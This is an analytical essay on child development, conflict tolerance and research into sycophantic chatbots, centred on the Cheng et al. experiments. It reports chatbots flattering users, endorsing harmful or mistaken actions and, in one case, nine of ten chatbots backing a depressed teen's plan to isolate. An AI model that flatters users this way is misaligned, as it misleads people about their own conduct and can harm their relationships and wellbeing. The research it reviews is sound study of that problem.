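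In one study, children rejected by more classmates at 7 understood faux pas less well at 8, even after the researchers allowed for vocabulary and earlier scores. Rejection at 9 also predicted poorer understanding at 10, and poorer understanding at 10 predicted more rejection at 11. These results fit the idea that rejected children miss out on practice, but something else about a child, such as trouble controlling her temper, could affect both rejection and understanding. Only four of the 16 links over time that the researchers tested were significant.

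Other studies also link theory of mind to children's relationships with other children, but the correlations are modest. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Worse Theory of Mind in Only-Children Compared to Children With Siblings*, tested 120 children aged 3 to 6 and found that children without siblings did worse on false-belief tasks than first-born children with siblings. *Meta-Analysis of Theory of Mind and Peer Popularity* (2015) covered 2,096 children and found a correlation of 0.19 between theory of mind and popularity, so each explains less than 4% of the variation in the other.

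On balance, the evidence suggests that children learn to reason about other people by hearing what others think and by having to explain why someone did not act as expected. A quarrel can provide both (research on quarrels with peers and parents tests this more directly), but so can a story and a patient adult. The evidence therefore does not show that children need friction, and none of the experiments tested whether taking disagreement away from children harms their social reasoning.

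### How children decide whom to believe

Children often cannot check what someone tells them, so they have to judge the person instead. In the classic experiment, two adults name familiar objects, and one of them keeps getting the names wrong. When the same adults later give different names for an unfamiliar object, children aged about 4 and over tend to believe the one who was right before.

Children also notice confidence. Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014), in *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, showed 96 children aged 4 and 5 videos of two women who disagreed about unusual animals. One spoke confidently, while the other shrugged and said "I guess". Children who knew nothing else about the women sided with the confident one 59% of the time. Another group had first heard the confident woman say that whales live in the ground, while the hesitant woman was right about every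 animal. The younger half of this group then sided with the confident woman 49% of the time, no different from guessing, and the older half only 32%.

Judging whether a person's confidence matches their accuracy is a subtler skill that develops later. Brosseau-Liard and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with two witnesses to an accident, each of whom was right once and wrong once. One was confident both times, and the other was confident only when she was right. Adults preferred the second witness, because her confidence was a sign that she was right. Children aged 5 to 6 preferred the first, and so did adults who had to do another mental task at the same time.

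Children also consider whether informants agree. In *Going With the Flow* (2009), Kathleen Corriveau, Maria Fusaro and Paul Harris found that 3- and 4-year-olds usually sided with the majority when one adult in a small group disagreed with the rest about what a new word meant. But Asaba, Hembacher and colleagues (2018), in *Young children use statistical evidence to infer the informativeness of praise*, cite research in which even school-age children tended to accept one person's favourable opinion of a child or a child's drawing over several unfavourable ones.

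Asaba and colleagues suspected that children rely on how nice a teacher is when they cannot see the work themselves. They showed 40 children aged 4 and 5 two teachers looking at another child's tracings, three good and three bad. One teacher called all six great, and the other praised only the good ones. The children had made two tracings of their own, which were now hidden in envelopes, and they learned that each teacher had praised one of them. When asked which tracing was better, 72.5% of the children chose the one the selective teacher had praised. Preschoolers can therefore discount a person's praise, provided they have seen her praise bad work.

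These experiments show what groups of children tend to do, but individual children may be much less consistent. *(In)Sensitivity to Accuracy?* discusses studies in which the same child chose differently when the task was repeated or when the order of presentation changed.

### Why an agreeable chatbot may defeat these cues

Several recent papers argue that chatbots undermine the cues children rely on. In a review, Franny Philos Sophia claims that training on human ratings favours persuasive fluency over well-calibrated confidence, so a chatbot can sound equally sure when it is right and when it is wrong. Sophia expects some children to depend on chatbots uncritically and others to reject them altogether, without either group learning to check their answers. The review contains no new data, but the experiments on trust make parts of the argument plausible.

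Past accuracy is a good guide when answers can be checked. A chatbot that is usually right about chemistry homework earns some trust, but a child may extend that trust to its opinion of her friend, which nobody can check. The chatbot always sounds confident, like the first witness, whom 5- and 6-year-olds preferred. Its agreement is misleading too, because it may only be repeating the child's own view. If Ella asked the same chatbot about the lunch, it might take Ella's side, but the girl would never see that conversation. She also doesn't see the chatbot praise other people's bad decisions, the kind of evidence that allowed preschoolers to discount the generous teacher. She could get such evidence by telling the story as though she were Ella, but few children would think of that.

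Evidence also suggests that children are not especially gullible about machines. *Living in a digital ecology* reports an experiment with 180 Chinese preschoolers, who trusted voice assistants and robots only if the machines had been accurate before, but trusted people even after mistakes. In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, older children trusted robots and human partners less than younger children and adults did, and errors made them more sceptical still. *Children’s Trust in AI Chatbots*, a student project at the University of Michigan, found that children chose a grown-up over a chatbot for questions about their health 60% of the time. Researchers in Uppsala have also had children choose between ChatGPT and a parent. The robot and voice-assistant experiments relied on mistakes that children could recognise, so they are weak evidence of how children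 would treat a machine's judgement on a quarrel, where a mistake might not show for weeks, if ever.

Compton and Nagendran (2026), in *AI Should Not Only Be Helpful. It Should Be Contingent*, describe the problem in terms of feedback. Contingent feedback varies with what a person does. For example, a friend may stay upset after a clumsy apology but forgive a better one. A chatbot that approves of every message, whether considerate or cruel, gives a teenager no way to tell the two apart. Compton and Nagendran want chatbots to say when an apology is good as well as when it is bad, and they don't object to warmth. Their account fits the praise experiment well, but they offer no data on whether flattery slows adolescents' learning, which they list as a question for future research.

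Jiao, Murali and Afroogh (2026), in *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users*, blame the problem in their title on the adults who rate chatbot replies. They imagine a socially anxious teenager who fears that all her peers dislike her. A chatbot could sympathise without questioning this, or ask what evidence she has. They expect adult raters to prefer the sympathetic reply because raters judge it in isolation and never learn how the teenager is doing six months later. This is a reasonable criticism of training on ratings, but the example is hypothetical, and the paper's title goes well beyond its evidence. They propose a chatbot that avoids mirroring emotion, but this could also remove the acknowledgement of feelings that a lonely teenager needs.

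An adviser who hears only one side and rarely mentions the other person's view withholds the feedback that seems to help most. If the girl tells the chatbot that Ella won't care about the group chat and it agrees, she neither hears Ella's version nor has to explain why Ella might care. If the chatbot's approval then persuades her to avoid Ella, nobody will correct her prediction. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied how flattering advice affects people's willingness to make up after a conflict, but their participants were adults.

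A chatbot's failure to prompt a child to consider the other person may matter most in early adolescence. A 5-year-old is unlikely to consult a chatbot alone about a quarrel, and an 18-year-old will more often think of the other person unprompted. A 13-year-old can usually work out how the other person feels if someone asks her to. A chatbot could ask, "What would Ella say happened at lunch?", which is similar to the questions teachers used in the successful training programmes.

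## Conflict tolerance and how it is acquired

Suppose the 14-year-old works out how Ella sees the lunch and goes to talk to her. Ella may cry, shout or bring up something from last year. Conflict tolerance is the ability to stay in a conversation like this without running off, hitting back or agreeing to everything at once. It is a working term with no standard test, but psychologists do measure four related traits and habits.

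| What psychologists measure | What it means | How it might show when Ella gets angry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distress tolerance | How well a person can bear an unpleasant feeling, judged by questionnaire or by how soon they quit a frustrating task | The girl feels sick but keeps listening |
| Conflict-resolution style | Whether a person usually negotiates, uses force or threats, or withdraws | She offers to add Ella to the chat, threatens to tell the others, or walks off |
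| Rejection sensitivity | A tendency to expect rejection anxiously, see it readily and overreact to it | She hears "I need to think" as the end of the friendship |
| Avoidance | Staying away from whatever causes anxiety | She eats lunch somewhere else for a week |

A child can do well on one part of conflict tolerance and badly on another. A boy who stays calm under pressure may still insist on winning every argument, and a girl who dreads rejection may negotiate well with her sister. A claim that chatbots weaken conflict tolerance should therefore specify which part they weaken.

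If the girl apologises for everything, including what Ella did, she can look tolerant of conflict, but she is ending the argument because she can't bear it. *The Autonomy-Connection Challenge in Adolescent Peer Relationships* (Allen and Loeb, 2015) describes the task adolescents face as connecting with their peers while remaining their own person. In *Predictors of Susceptibility to Peer Influence Regarding Substance Use in Adolescence* (Allen and colleagues, 2012), 157 adolescents discussed a disagreement with their mothers at age 13. Those who argued their case with reasons were later less swayed by their friends' drinking and drug use.

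Conflict tolerance doesn't require putting up with cruelty. A boy whose friend humiliates him every week may do best to end the friendship, and telling the friend why probably takes more conflict tolerance than staying and saying nothing.

### How often young people quarrel

Children get a lot of practice with conflict. Laurie Kramer and colleagues recorded siblings aged 3 to 7 at home and counted about 3.5 conflicts an hour. When the psychologist Brett Laursen asked American high-school students about the previous day, they reported about seven disagreements on average, more with their mothers than with anyone else.

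Such figures depend heavily on the question. According to *Future Directions in the Study of Close Relationships* (Laursen and Hafen, 2009), people report more conflict when researchers ask about disagreeing than when they ask about quarrelling or fighting, and higher rates for the previous day than for the past week or month. The two people involved often don't agree on whether they had a disagreement.

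Most arguments at home are about everyday matters. *Parent–Adolescent Conflict* surveyed Hong Kong adolescents during the 2019 protests and found that 59% reported conflict over smartphones, 48% over bedtime and 39% over fighting with siblings. Only 24% reported conflict over political views, but those arguments were the most intense.

Conflicts with friends differ from conflicts with parents because a friend can leave. According to research reviewed in *The Role of Agreeableness, Neuroticism, and Relationship-Specific Features* (Bleckmann, Wieczorek and Wagner, 2024), adolescents argue with parents mostly about responsibilities, independence and school, and they try to get their way. With peers they argue about the relationship itself, and they usually choose tactics that are unlikely to end it. *Children's Friendship Relations* (Newcomb and Bagwell, 1995), a meta-analysis, found that friends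 had about as much conflict as non-friends but put more effort into resolving it.

Two meta-analyses led by Laursen describe how conflict changes with age. *Reconsidering Changes in Parent-Child Conflict across Adolescence* (1998) found that arguments with parents become less frequent from early to late adolescence, although they grow angrier between the early and middle teens. *A Developmental Meta-Analysis of Peer Conflict Resolution* (2001) found that children often settle disputes with peers by coercion, while adolescents and young adults mostly negotiate. Some of this difference may be due to how the data were collected, since researchers tend to watch young children quarrel but ask older participants to describe their quarrels, and people may remember themselves as more reasonable than they were.

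How teenagers handle conflict seems to depend less on their age than on the relationship. In *Interpersonal Conflict During Adolescence* (1994), Laursen and W. Andrew Collins found no dramatic shifts in conflict behaviour with age or maturity, but consistent differences between relationships and settings. For example, a girl may negotiate with a friend but scream at her brother.

### When conflict helps and when it harms

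Laursen and Hafen argue that whether conflict is good for young people depends on how they handle it. In constructive conflicts, people stay fairly calm, cooperate and negotiate an outcome both can accept. In coercive ones, they get angry, use threats or force, and one side loses. Some conflicts stop without a resolution. All the research that links conflict to benefits concerns the constructive kind, and Laursen and Hafen know of no evidence that coercive conflict does anyone good.

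The amount of conflict also matters, but differently in good and bad relationships. In a 2007 study that Laursen and Hafen describe, Ryan Adams and Laursen examined how the frequency of adolescents' arguments with parents and friends related to their school grades, delinquency and social withdrawal. In good relationships, adolescents with an average amount of conflict did as well as or better than those with none, but above that level, more conflict went with worse outcomes. In poor relationships, every increase in conflict went with worse outcomes.

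Laursen and Hafen suggest that people who never disagree have to suppress what they want, which makes a relationship feel less close. If you tell a supportive friend that you hate her teasing, she can stop, whereas a hostile friend may tease you more. This would explain why avoiding conflict does more harm in a good relationship than in a bad one. The explanation is a hypothesis, however, and the 2007 study cannot show that a few arguments improved anyone's grades, since families that never argue might also be families that don't talk.

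Psychological problems can also lead to conflict. In a study on the Isle of Wight in the 1970s, adolescents with psychiatric problems were twice as likely as others to report serious arguments with their parents. The arguments may have caused the problems or resulted from them. Bleckmann and colleagues surveyed 571 German adolescents averaging 16 years old and another 233 averaging about 18. They found that anxious and easily stressed adolescents had more conflict, according to the adolescents themselves and to their parents and peers.

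Some studies make conflict look worse than it is by counting abuse as conflict. *Interpersonal Conflict, School Connectedness and Depressive Symptoms in Chinese Adolescents* measured conflict with fathers by asking about humiliation and beatings as well as serious quarrels. If adolescents who score high on such a scale are more depressed, that is weak evidence that arguing over bedtime is bad for them.

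The evidence for benefits is thinner and mostly concerns children's thinking. Laursen and Hafen cite a study of preteens in which constructive conflict between friends was associated with better problem-solving, particularly on hard problems. Other research links conflict with siblings and friends to a better understanding of other people's feelings. Children seem to gain more from conflict with peers than with parents, largely because peers more often make them justify and elaborate their views, so the benefit may come from explaining those views rather than from the conflict itself.

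A child who makes up with a friend learns that somebody can be furious with her on Tuesday and sit next to her on Friday. Explaining herself in a calm discussion doesn't teach her this. Thao Ha, a psychologist at Arizona State University, has filmed teenage couples discussing jealousy. Some dismissed the subject, some attacked, and some could say that they felt jealous and talk about it. In the Center for the Developing Adolescent's *Adolescence, AI, and the Future of Authentic Human Connection* (2026), she says that teenagers build a "menu" of responses by practising them, and that how they learn to resolve conflict predicts their mental health and the quality of their later relationships.

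Research on psychotherapy comes closest to measuring the value of repair. Chris Muran, a therapy researcher interviewed in *The Gift of Rupture* (Freeman, 2025), thinks that periods of tension between therapist and client are inevitable and that repairing them can improve the outcome. *Alliance Rupture Repair* (2018), a meta-analysis by Catherine Eubanks, Muran and Jeremy Safran, covered 11 studies with 1,314 patients and found a correlation of 0.29 between repair and improvement. But a therapist, unlike Ella, is trained in repair and paid to stay calm, and patients who are improving anyway may find it easier to make up with their therapist.

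On this evidence, the number of quarrels is a poor measure of what a child is learning. *Parent-adolescent conflict*, a survey of Vietnamese adolescents, found no link between how often they had conflict with their parents and how warm the atmosphere was at home. If chatbots halved the number of teenage arguments, the effect could be good or bad, depending on which arguments disappeared and whether people still made up after the rest.

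### How avoidance maintains anxiety

A child who fears an argument can relieve the fear at once by avoiding the argument. The girl plans to speak to Ella, feels sick at the thought, and decides to leave it until next week. That relief makes her more likely to put it off again. She also never finds out whether the conversation would have been as bad as she expected. Psychologists treat this cycle with exposure, in which the child faces the feared situation in manageable steps until she learns that she can cope.

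Well-meaning parents often help a child avoid things he fears. They order for him in restaurants, let him skip parties or ring a classmate's mother to settle a dispute. Psychologists call this accommodation. In *Family Accommodation in Pediatric Anxiety Disorders* (2013), Eli Lebowitz and colleagues found that nearly all the parents of 75 anxious children accommodated their child's fears to some extent, and that parents of children with worse symptoms did it more. This correlation does not show whether accommodation worsens anxiety or is a response to it.

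*Parent-Based Treatment as Efficacious as Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Childhood Anxiety* (2020) reports a later trial that gives better evidence. Lebowitz and colleagues assigned 124 children aged 7 to 14 with anxiety disorders to one of two treatments. In one group the children had standard therapy, including exposure. In the other the therapist saw only the parents and taught them to accommodate their child's anxiety less. Both groups of children improved about as much. The trial does not isolate the effect of accommodation, because the parents also learned to be more supportive and there was no untreated group.

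The trained parents learned to tell the child both that the fear was real and that the child could cope with it. They accepted the feeling without endorsing the avoidance, as the kind but challenging reply about the group chat does. A flattering chatbot is more likely to approve of both the feeling and the avoidance. The psychiatrist Andrew Clark posed as a troubled teenager and put bad ideas to ten chatbots, according to a tip sheet from Children and Screens, a research organisation. When he posed as a depressed girl who planned to stay in her bedroom for a month without human contact, nine of them supported the plan.

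In the same tip sheet, the psychologist Anne Maheux describes a possible loop in which anxious young people choose chatbots over people, get less social practice, and become more anxious. Clark reports that his patients with weak social skills sometimes become absorbed in AI and find it harder to use their skills with people. Both are expert opinions, though the accommodation studies make the loop plausible for children with anxiety disorders. Those studies concern parents, who control far more of a child's life than a chatbot does.

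### Perry's defence of social friction

The best-known argument that flattering AI deprives people of useful conflict comes from Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. *In defense of social friction* (2026), her two-page commentary in *Science*, accompanied the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. By social friction she means the pushback, criticism and misunderstandings that come with dealing with other people. Taken together with her remarks to journalists, the argument runs roughly as follows:

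1. Social life is rarely smooth, because people are not perfectly attuned to each other.
2. Friction feels bad, but people learn from it. It deepens relationships and develops moral understanding.
3. Sycophancy is the opposite of friction. A chatbot that agrees unconditionally gives people distorted feedback about how they have behaved.
4. The problem will not correct itself. People enjoy the flattery and are largely unaware of the danger, and companies that measure success by engagement have little reason to change.
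5. So the more feedback of this kind people get, the less they will know how to handle real relationships.

The Miami Herald's *AI flattery undermining our ability to handle criticism, study finds* reports that Perry sees a particular risk for young people and the socially isolated, who could end up in an echo chamber.

Research on how often conflict occurs amply supports the first premise. The second is true of some friction, but the Miami Herald reports that she calls friction essential to moral growth. That claim is stronger than the evidence supports, because children also learn about other minds from stories and calm discussion. The fourth premise is plausible, although companies do have some reason to change. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o within days of users mocking it.

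The argument is weakest in the step from the third premise to the conclusion. A chatbot's bad feedback makes someone worse at relationships only if it replaces other people's feedback or changes how that person responds to it. If the girl gets an hour of flattery at night and Ella's honest opinion at lunch the next day, she may lose very little.

### Is all friction worth defending?

Much of the social friction in young people's lives, such as bullying, is harmful. Spark & Stitch Institute's *When Friendship Goes Frictionless* describes workshops in which adults recall their teenage friendships. Some remember the excitement of being close to someone, while others remember exclusion, loneliness or cruelty. For a child whose friends are cruel, an evening with a pleasant chatbot might be a welcome rest, and Laursen and Hafen's model suggests that avoiding conflict in bad relationships does little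 damage.

A good reply for Perry would be that she is defending disagreement between people who care about each other. Chatbots are also unlikely to remove the worst friction, since children will still have to deal with bullies at school and siblings at home. The easiest conflicts to avoid are optional ones, such as telling a friend that she hurt you, and these are probably among the most useful. However, Perry's reply would give up the idea that friction is valuable in general. It would also imply that a chatbot helps a teenager when it calms her down before she sends a vicious message, even though this reduces friction.

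Another objection is that children get more practice at disagreeing than they need. A teenager who has seven disagreements a day has about 49 a week. If a chatbot replaced one of them every week, she would lose about 2% of her practice. Most young people who discuss personal problems with AI do so less than weekly. Laursen and Hafen think a fairly small number of constructive conflicts probably provides most of the benefit.

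For the average teenager this objection seems right to me only in part.

Most of those 49 disagreements are trivial, and the ones young people take to a chatbot are probably more serious. Laursen and Hafen say nobody knows which conflicts matter most for development, so losing a few important ones could do more harm than the percentage suggests. Averages also don't show which children are most at risk. A shy boy with one friend may have only a handful of serious disagreements outside his family in a year, and if he avoids those, he may become more afraid of the next one.

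Bleckmann and colleagues cite an American study in which adolescents reported less conflict with family and peers as the pandemic went on. This is a weak test of whether having less conflict harms later friendships, because lockdowns also took away school, parties and sport, and those losses could also explain any later trouble with friends. On balance, the objection is convincing for sociable teenagers who use chatbots occasionally, but much weaker for anxious or isolated ones who use them heavily.

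### How a chatbot could reduce the practice

A flattering chatbot could reduce useful practice in at least three ways. It could end the user's wish to talk to the other person, harden the user's position, or make ordinary disagreement feel worse in comparison.

If the girl feels better after talking to the chatbot, she may see no need to talk to Ella. Myra Cheng, who led the *Science* study, became interested in the subject after undergraduates told her that their peers used AI for relationship advice and to draft breakup texts, according to Michigan Public's *Sycophantic AI flatters and suggests you are not to blame* (2026). "AI makes it really easy to avoid friction with other people," she told Stanford (2026). The girl loses practice only if she would probably have talked to Ella otherwise, and if the comfort replaces that conversation instead of giving her the courage to start it. A chatbot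 could also lead to more practice. Alison Lee, who studies young people's relationships and AI, described to the Center for the Developing Adolescent a high-school student who didn't know how to approach a friend after an argument. A chatbot that suggested an opening sentence might give that student practice she would otherwise miss.

A chatbot could also make conversations worse without changing how many there are. If it tells the girl that she was right, she might go to Ella to demand an apology. A constructive conflict could then turn coercive, and she might have more arguments but learn less from them. For this to happen, she must still be certain when she sees Ella and remain so after hearing Ella's side. If Ella says, "You laughed at me last month, and I didn't start a chat about it," the girl might quickly reconsider, unless she has become too sure of herself to listen.

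The effect on comparisons would be slower. Maheux warns that young people used to agreeable AI may come to expect friends, partners and parents never to disagree with them. Ella's ordinary annoyance could then feel like an attack, much as it does to someone with high rejection sensitivity. *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related effect, "norm leakage", in which people carry habits from effortless, compliant chatbots into their dealings with each other. The paper cites early experimental evidence of short-term spillover, but the long-term effect is a hypothesis.

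Comparing people with chatbots would harm children only if they judged people by a chatbot's standard, and many may expect different things from each. A child who talks to a chatbot every night and has few friends has less to compare it with. Researchers could look for this effect by following children over several years to see whether similar disagreements upset them more as their chatbot use grows.

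## What flattering AI did to adults in experiments

In experiments, adults who used a flattering chatbot were surer that they had been right in a quarrel than adults who used a disapproving one, but the disapproving chatbot may have lowered people's certainty as much as the flattering one raised it. Flattering chatbots also left adults slightly less satisfied with the people around them.

The best-known results come from the *Science* paper that Perry's commentary accompanied. Cheng and colleagues first measured how often chatbots endorse what users have done, then ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults, whose average age was 38.

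### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models between March and August 2025. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, one model each from Anthropic and Google, and seven models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba that anyone can download. Each model replied to three sets of texts:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice, which people had already answered on the website Reddit or in advice columns
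- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong (in all of these, other users had decided that they were)
- 6,560 statements about doing something harmful, such as lying about having sent some documents

In the *Science* paper, models responding to requests for advice endorsed the user's actions about 87% of the time, with a range of 77% to 94% between models. This was more than twice the human rate of 39%. The paper describes the models' rate as 48% higher, meaning 48 percentage points. Its overall figure of 49% also seems to be in percentage points, although Scientific American reported it as "49 percent more likely". A relative increase of 49% over the human rate of 39% would put the models at only 58%.

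These rates leave out most of the replies. Two trained students who checked the scoring usually agreed on whether a reply clearly endorsed or clearly rejected an action, but not on subtler replies, so Cheng and colleagues counted only the clear ones. That excluded between 57% and 86% of replies to the advice questions, depending on the model, and 68% of the human replies. GPT-5 clearly endorsed the user in 39% of all its replies, GPT-4o in 19% and humans in 12%. The two smallest models did so about as often as humans. Most chatbots therefore side with users more than people do, but the gap is widest among the minority of replies that take a clear position.

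On average, the models cleared the poster in 51% of the Reddit cases when they could give only a verdict, and endorsed the poster in 56% when they could answer at length. One poster had found no bins in a park and left rubbish bags hanging on a tree. The human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". Another user had pretended to a girlfriend to be unemployed for two years. According to Stanford, a model replied that this behaviour, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

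Humans score 0% only because the researchers selected posts whose authors Reddit had condemned, and a model that answered at random would score 50%. The models' 51% could therefore result from poor judgement instead of flattery. Flattery is the more likely explanation, because the longer replies contain compliments and the models also had a high endorsement rate on the advice questions.

There was no human comparison for the harmful statements. The models endorsed 47% of them on average, again counting only clear replies. Alibaba's model endorsed 22%, Google's 25%, Anthropic's 29% and DeepSeek's 71%. GPT-5 endorsed 57%, but it took a clear position on only 8% of the statements.

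In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter published in *Science* in July 2026, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the use of popular online comments as the human baseline. Meng argued that these comments may not reflect how people treat each other in real life, where they flatter too (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). In their reply, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single human baseline is perfect, because users expect a chatbot to be an adviser at one moment and an assistant at the next. They had chosen outsiders with no stake in the conflict because many users think of AI as neutral. A second baseline, from paid online workers, gave similar results. Cheng and colleagues left open whether friends and relatives would differ more from chatbots or less.

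Meng's objection matters for adolescents because their alternative to a chatbot is usually a parent or a friend. If the 14-year-old asked her closest friend whether it was fair to leave Ella out, the friend might well say yes.

### Advice on somebody else's quarrel

In the first two experiments, 1,605 people each read one of four dilemmas posted on Reddit and imagined being the poster. Cheng and colleagues had picked dilemmas in which Reddit users judged the poster to be in the wrong but GPT-4o did not. In one, a man tells his parents at Christmas that his wife is pregnant. They are at his brother's house, and his brother's wife had a miscarriage three weeks earlier. In another, a 15-year-old girl hurts her mother by saying in front of the family that her aunt is the one who really raised her.

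Participants then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. They wrote a message to the other person and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they had been in the right. They also rated how strongly they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves, as a measure of their willingness to repair the relationship.

Whether the reply was flattering or critical made a large difference. In the first experiment, people who read the flattering reply rated themselves 2.04 points more in the right and 1.45 points less willing to make amends than those who read the critical one. In the second, the differences were 1.53 and 1.03 points. Half of those who read flattery apologised or admitted fault in their message, compared with three quarters of those who read criticism.

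Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone in the first experiment, so that some replies sounded like a close friend ("Hey there") and others like a machine. Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make repairs. This fits the distinction between warmth and endorsement, since changing the verdict did affect people's judgement.

In the second experiment, an AI wrote all the replies. The researchers told some participants that a person had written them and told the others the truth. People trusted the replies less and rated them lower when they thought an AI had written them, but flattery affected their judgement just as much. Knowing that advice comes from an AI therefore seems to offer little protection against flattery.

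Flattery had a larger effect on participants who considered their adviser more objective. Cheng and colleagues take this as a warning about people who think of AI as neutral. However, they measured this belief rather than assigning it at random, so participants may have considered the adviser objective because its flattering reply had convinced them.

### Advice on a real quarrel

The third experiment comes closest to what young people do with chatbots. Cheng and colleagues recruited 800 people who remembered a real conflict similar to one of four examples, such as leaving a sibling out of a party or telling someone that a friend had a crush on him. Each participant discussed the conflict with a chatbot over eight exchanges.

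Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-4o one of two sets of hidden instructions, which they publish in full. In one version, the chatbot was to regard the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and in the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both versions were to be polite and empathic, and not to suggest any action, such as an apology, unless the user asked about it. When the researchers gave the same conversations to ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5, those models endorsed users about as often as the flattering version did. The flattering version was therefore fairly realistic, but the disapproving one did not resemble any chatbot that companies sell.

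People who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points (about 25%) more in the right than the other group did, and 0.49 points (about 10%) less willing to make repairs.

In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery had an easily noticeable effect on people's certainty that they were right and a modest effect on their willingness to make repairs. If you picked one person at random from each group, the flattered person would feel more in the right about 67% of the time and be less willing to make repairs about 57% of the time. Both figures would be 50% if flattery had no effect. The 67% and 57% figures are estimates from the published margins of error and assume that the ratings roughly follow a bell curve.

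Becoming less willing to apologise is not always harmful. In the imagined dilemmas, outsiders had at least judged the person to be in the wrong. But for the real conflicts, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous situations in which either side might have a case, and they heard only the participant's side. Some participants had probably done nothing wrong, and for them the disapproving chatbot gave the worse advice. The experiment shows that a chatbot can change how people view their own quarrel, but not how often it made that view less accurate.

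This may happen because the flattering chatbot rarely brought up the other person's perspective. It mentioned how the other person might see things in fewer than 10% of its messages, while the disapproving chatbot did so much more often. Cheng and colleagues call this analysis of the conversations exploratory, and they did not test whether adding the missing perspective would undo the effect. Similar prompts to consider another person's perspective helped children in the training programmes on understanding other minds.

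### Trusting the flatterer

Across the experiments, participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than the critical ones. In the experiment with real conflicts, they also trusted the flattering chatbot 8% to 9% more, depending on the kind of trust, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. This fits Perry's point that companies have little reason to change. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) similarly found that people who discussed opinions or drafted emails with an AI designed to be objective considered it less respectful, satisfying and trustworthy than an ordinary or flattering one.

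A warning might help if people trust a flatterer because they don't notice the flattery. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with the flattering chatbot from the *Science* experiment. Some saw no label, and others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first stated that the chatbot was an AI, the second added that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third also warned that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

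The plain AI label changed nothing the researchers measured. The two stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less, consider it less objective and feel less inclined to return to it, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. They did not reliably make people less sure they were right or more willing to make amends.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change people's opinion of a flattering chatbot but not its effect on them. The contrast is less sharp than this suggests. People who saw the stronger warnings felt less in the right by 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations, only slightly less than the smallest shifts in trust, and the margin of error allows for a reduction of up to 0.2. The warnings could therefore help a little, but they clearly don't cancel the effect of the flattery.

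### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

A team that included several of the same researchers studied whether flattery changes how people feel about their friends, which a single conversation can't show. They ran five experiments with 3,075 American adults between January and April 2026.

In two of the shorter experiments, people asked either a flattering or a neutral chatbot about a personal problem. Those who used the flattering one felt that it gave them more emotional support and did more for their self-esteem. They also expected that it would take more effort to make themselves understood by the friend or relative they would normally have asked. Maheux fears this comparison effect in young people, though the participants here were only predicting how one conversation would go.

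In the main experiment, which lasted three weeks, researchers randomly assigned 1,364 participants to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none at all. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. The suggested topics were ones on which agreement could do damage, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep.

By the end of the experiment, people who used the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to their close friends and family. Their average satisfaction with real-life social interactions was 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who weren't flattered.

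The difference was small, and satisfaction was not among the four outcomes the researchers had named in advance as the most important. The participants did not withdraw from other people, and the mood of those with the flattering chatbot was no better or worse than that of those with the other chatbots. The trial therefore supports the idea that flattery makes human company slightly less satisfying, but not that it replaces human company, at least within three weeks.

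The flattering chatbot's effects on the main outcomes were no stronger among participants who had weaker social networks, were more agreeable, or had trusted AI advice more beforehand. The finding on social networks counts against the common assumption that isolated people are the most vulnerable, but the participants were all adults, so it is only indirect evidence about a lonely 13-year-old.

In the last of the five experiments, 500 people talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which, then chose one to continue with. The flattering chatbot was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it mostly said that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging chatbot more often praised its objectivity.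 Nearly half of the participants preferred a chatbot that didn't flatter them, which suggests that companies could sell one.

### Flattery compared with what?

Another experiment by the team behind the three-week trial seems to contradict the *Science* paper. The team compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one among 1,099 people and found no rise in blame or loss of perspective-taking after one conversation. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, however, one conversation shifted people's view of a quarrel by a full point.

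Much of the disagreement between the studies probably comes from what each team compared flattery with. In the *Science* experiment on real conflicts, people rated how much they were in the right on a 7-point scale. Their ratings averaged a little above 4 after talking to the disapproving chatbot and a little above 5 after talking to the flattering one. We can't tell from the experiment how they would have rated themselves without a chatbot. Flattery caused the whole difference if they would have said 4, but had no effect if they would have said 5 and the disapproving chatbot talked them down. Their rating may well have been somewhere in between.

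Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they left out a neutral condition, with good reason, because people often took neutral replies as agreement when the researchers tried them out. A girl who confesses that she started a group chat without Ella, and gets even-handed remarks about group chats, may conclude that she did nothing wrong. If neutral replies reassure people almost as much as flattering ones, an experiment comparing the two will find little difference, even if both make people surer of themselves.

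The two teams also asked different questions. Someone can feel more in the right without blaming the other person more, and can understand the other person's view but still refuse to apologise. So the null result in the additional experiment doesn't refute the *Science* paper, but it makes it harder to attribute the harm to flattery rather than to the absence of criticism.

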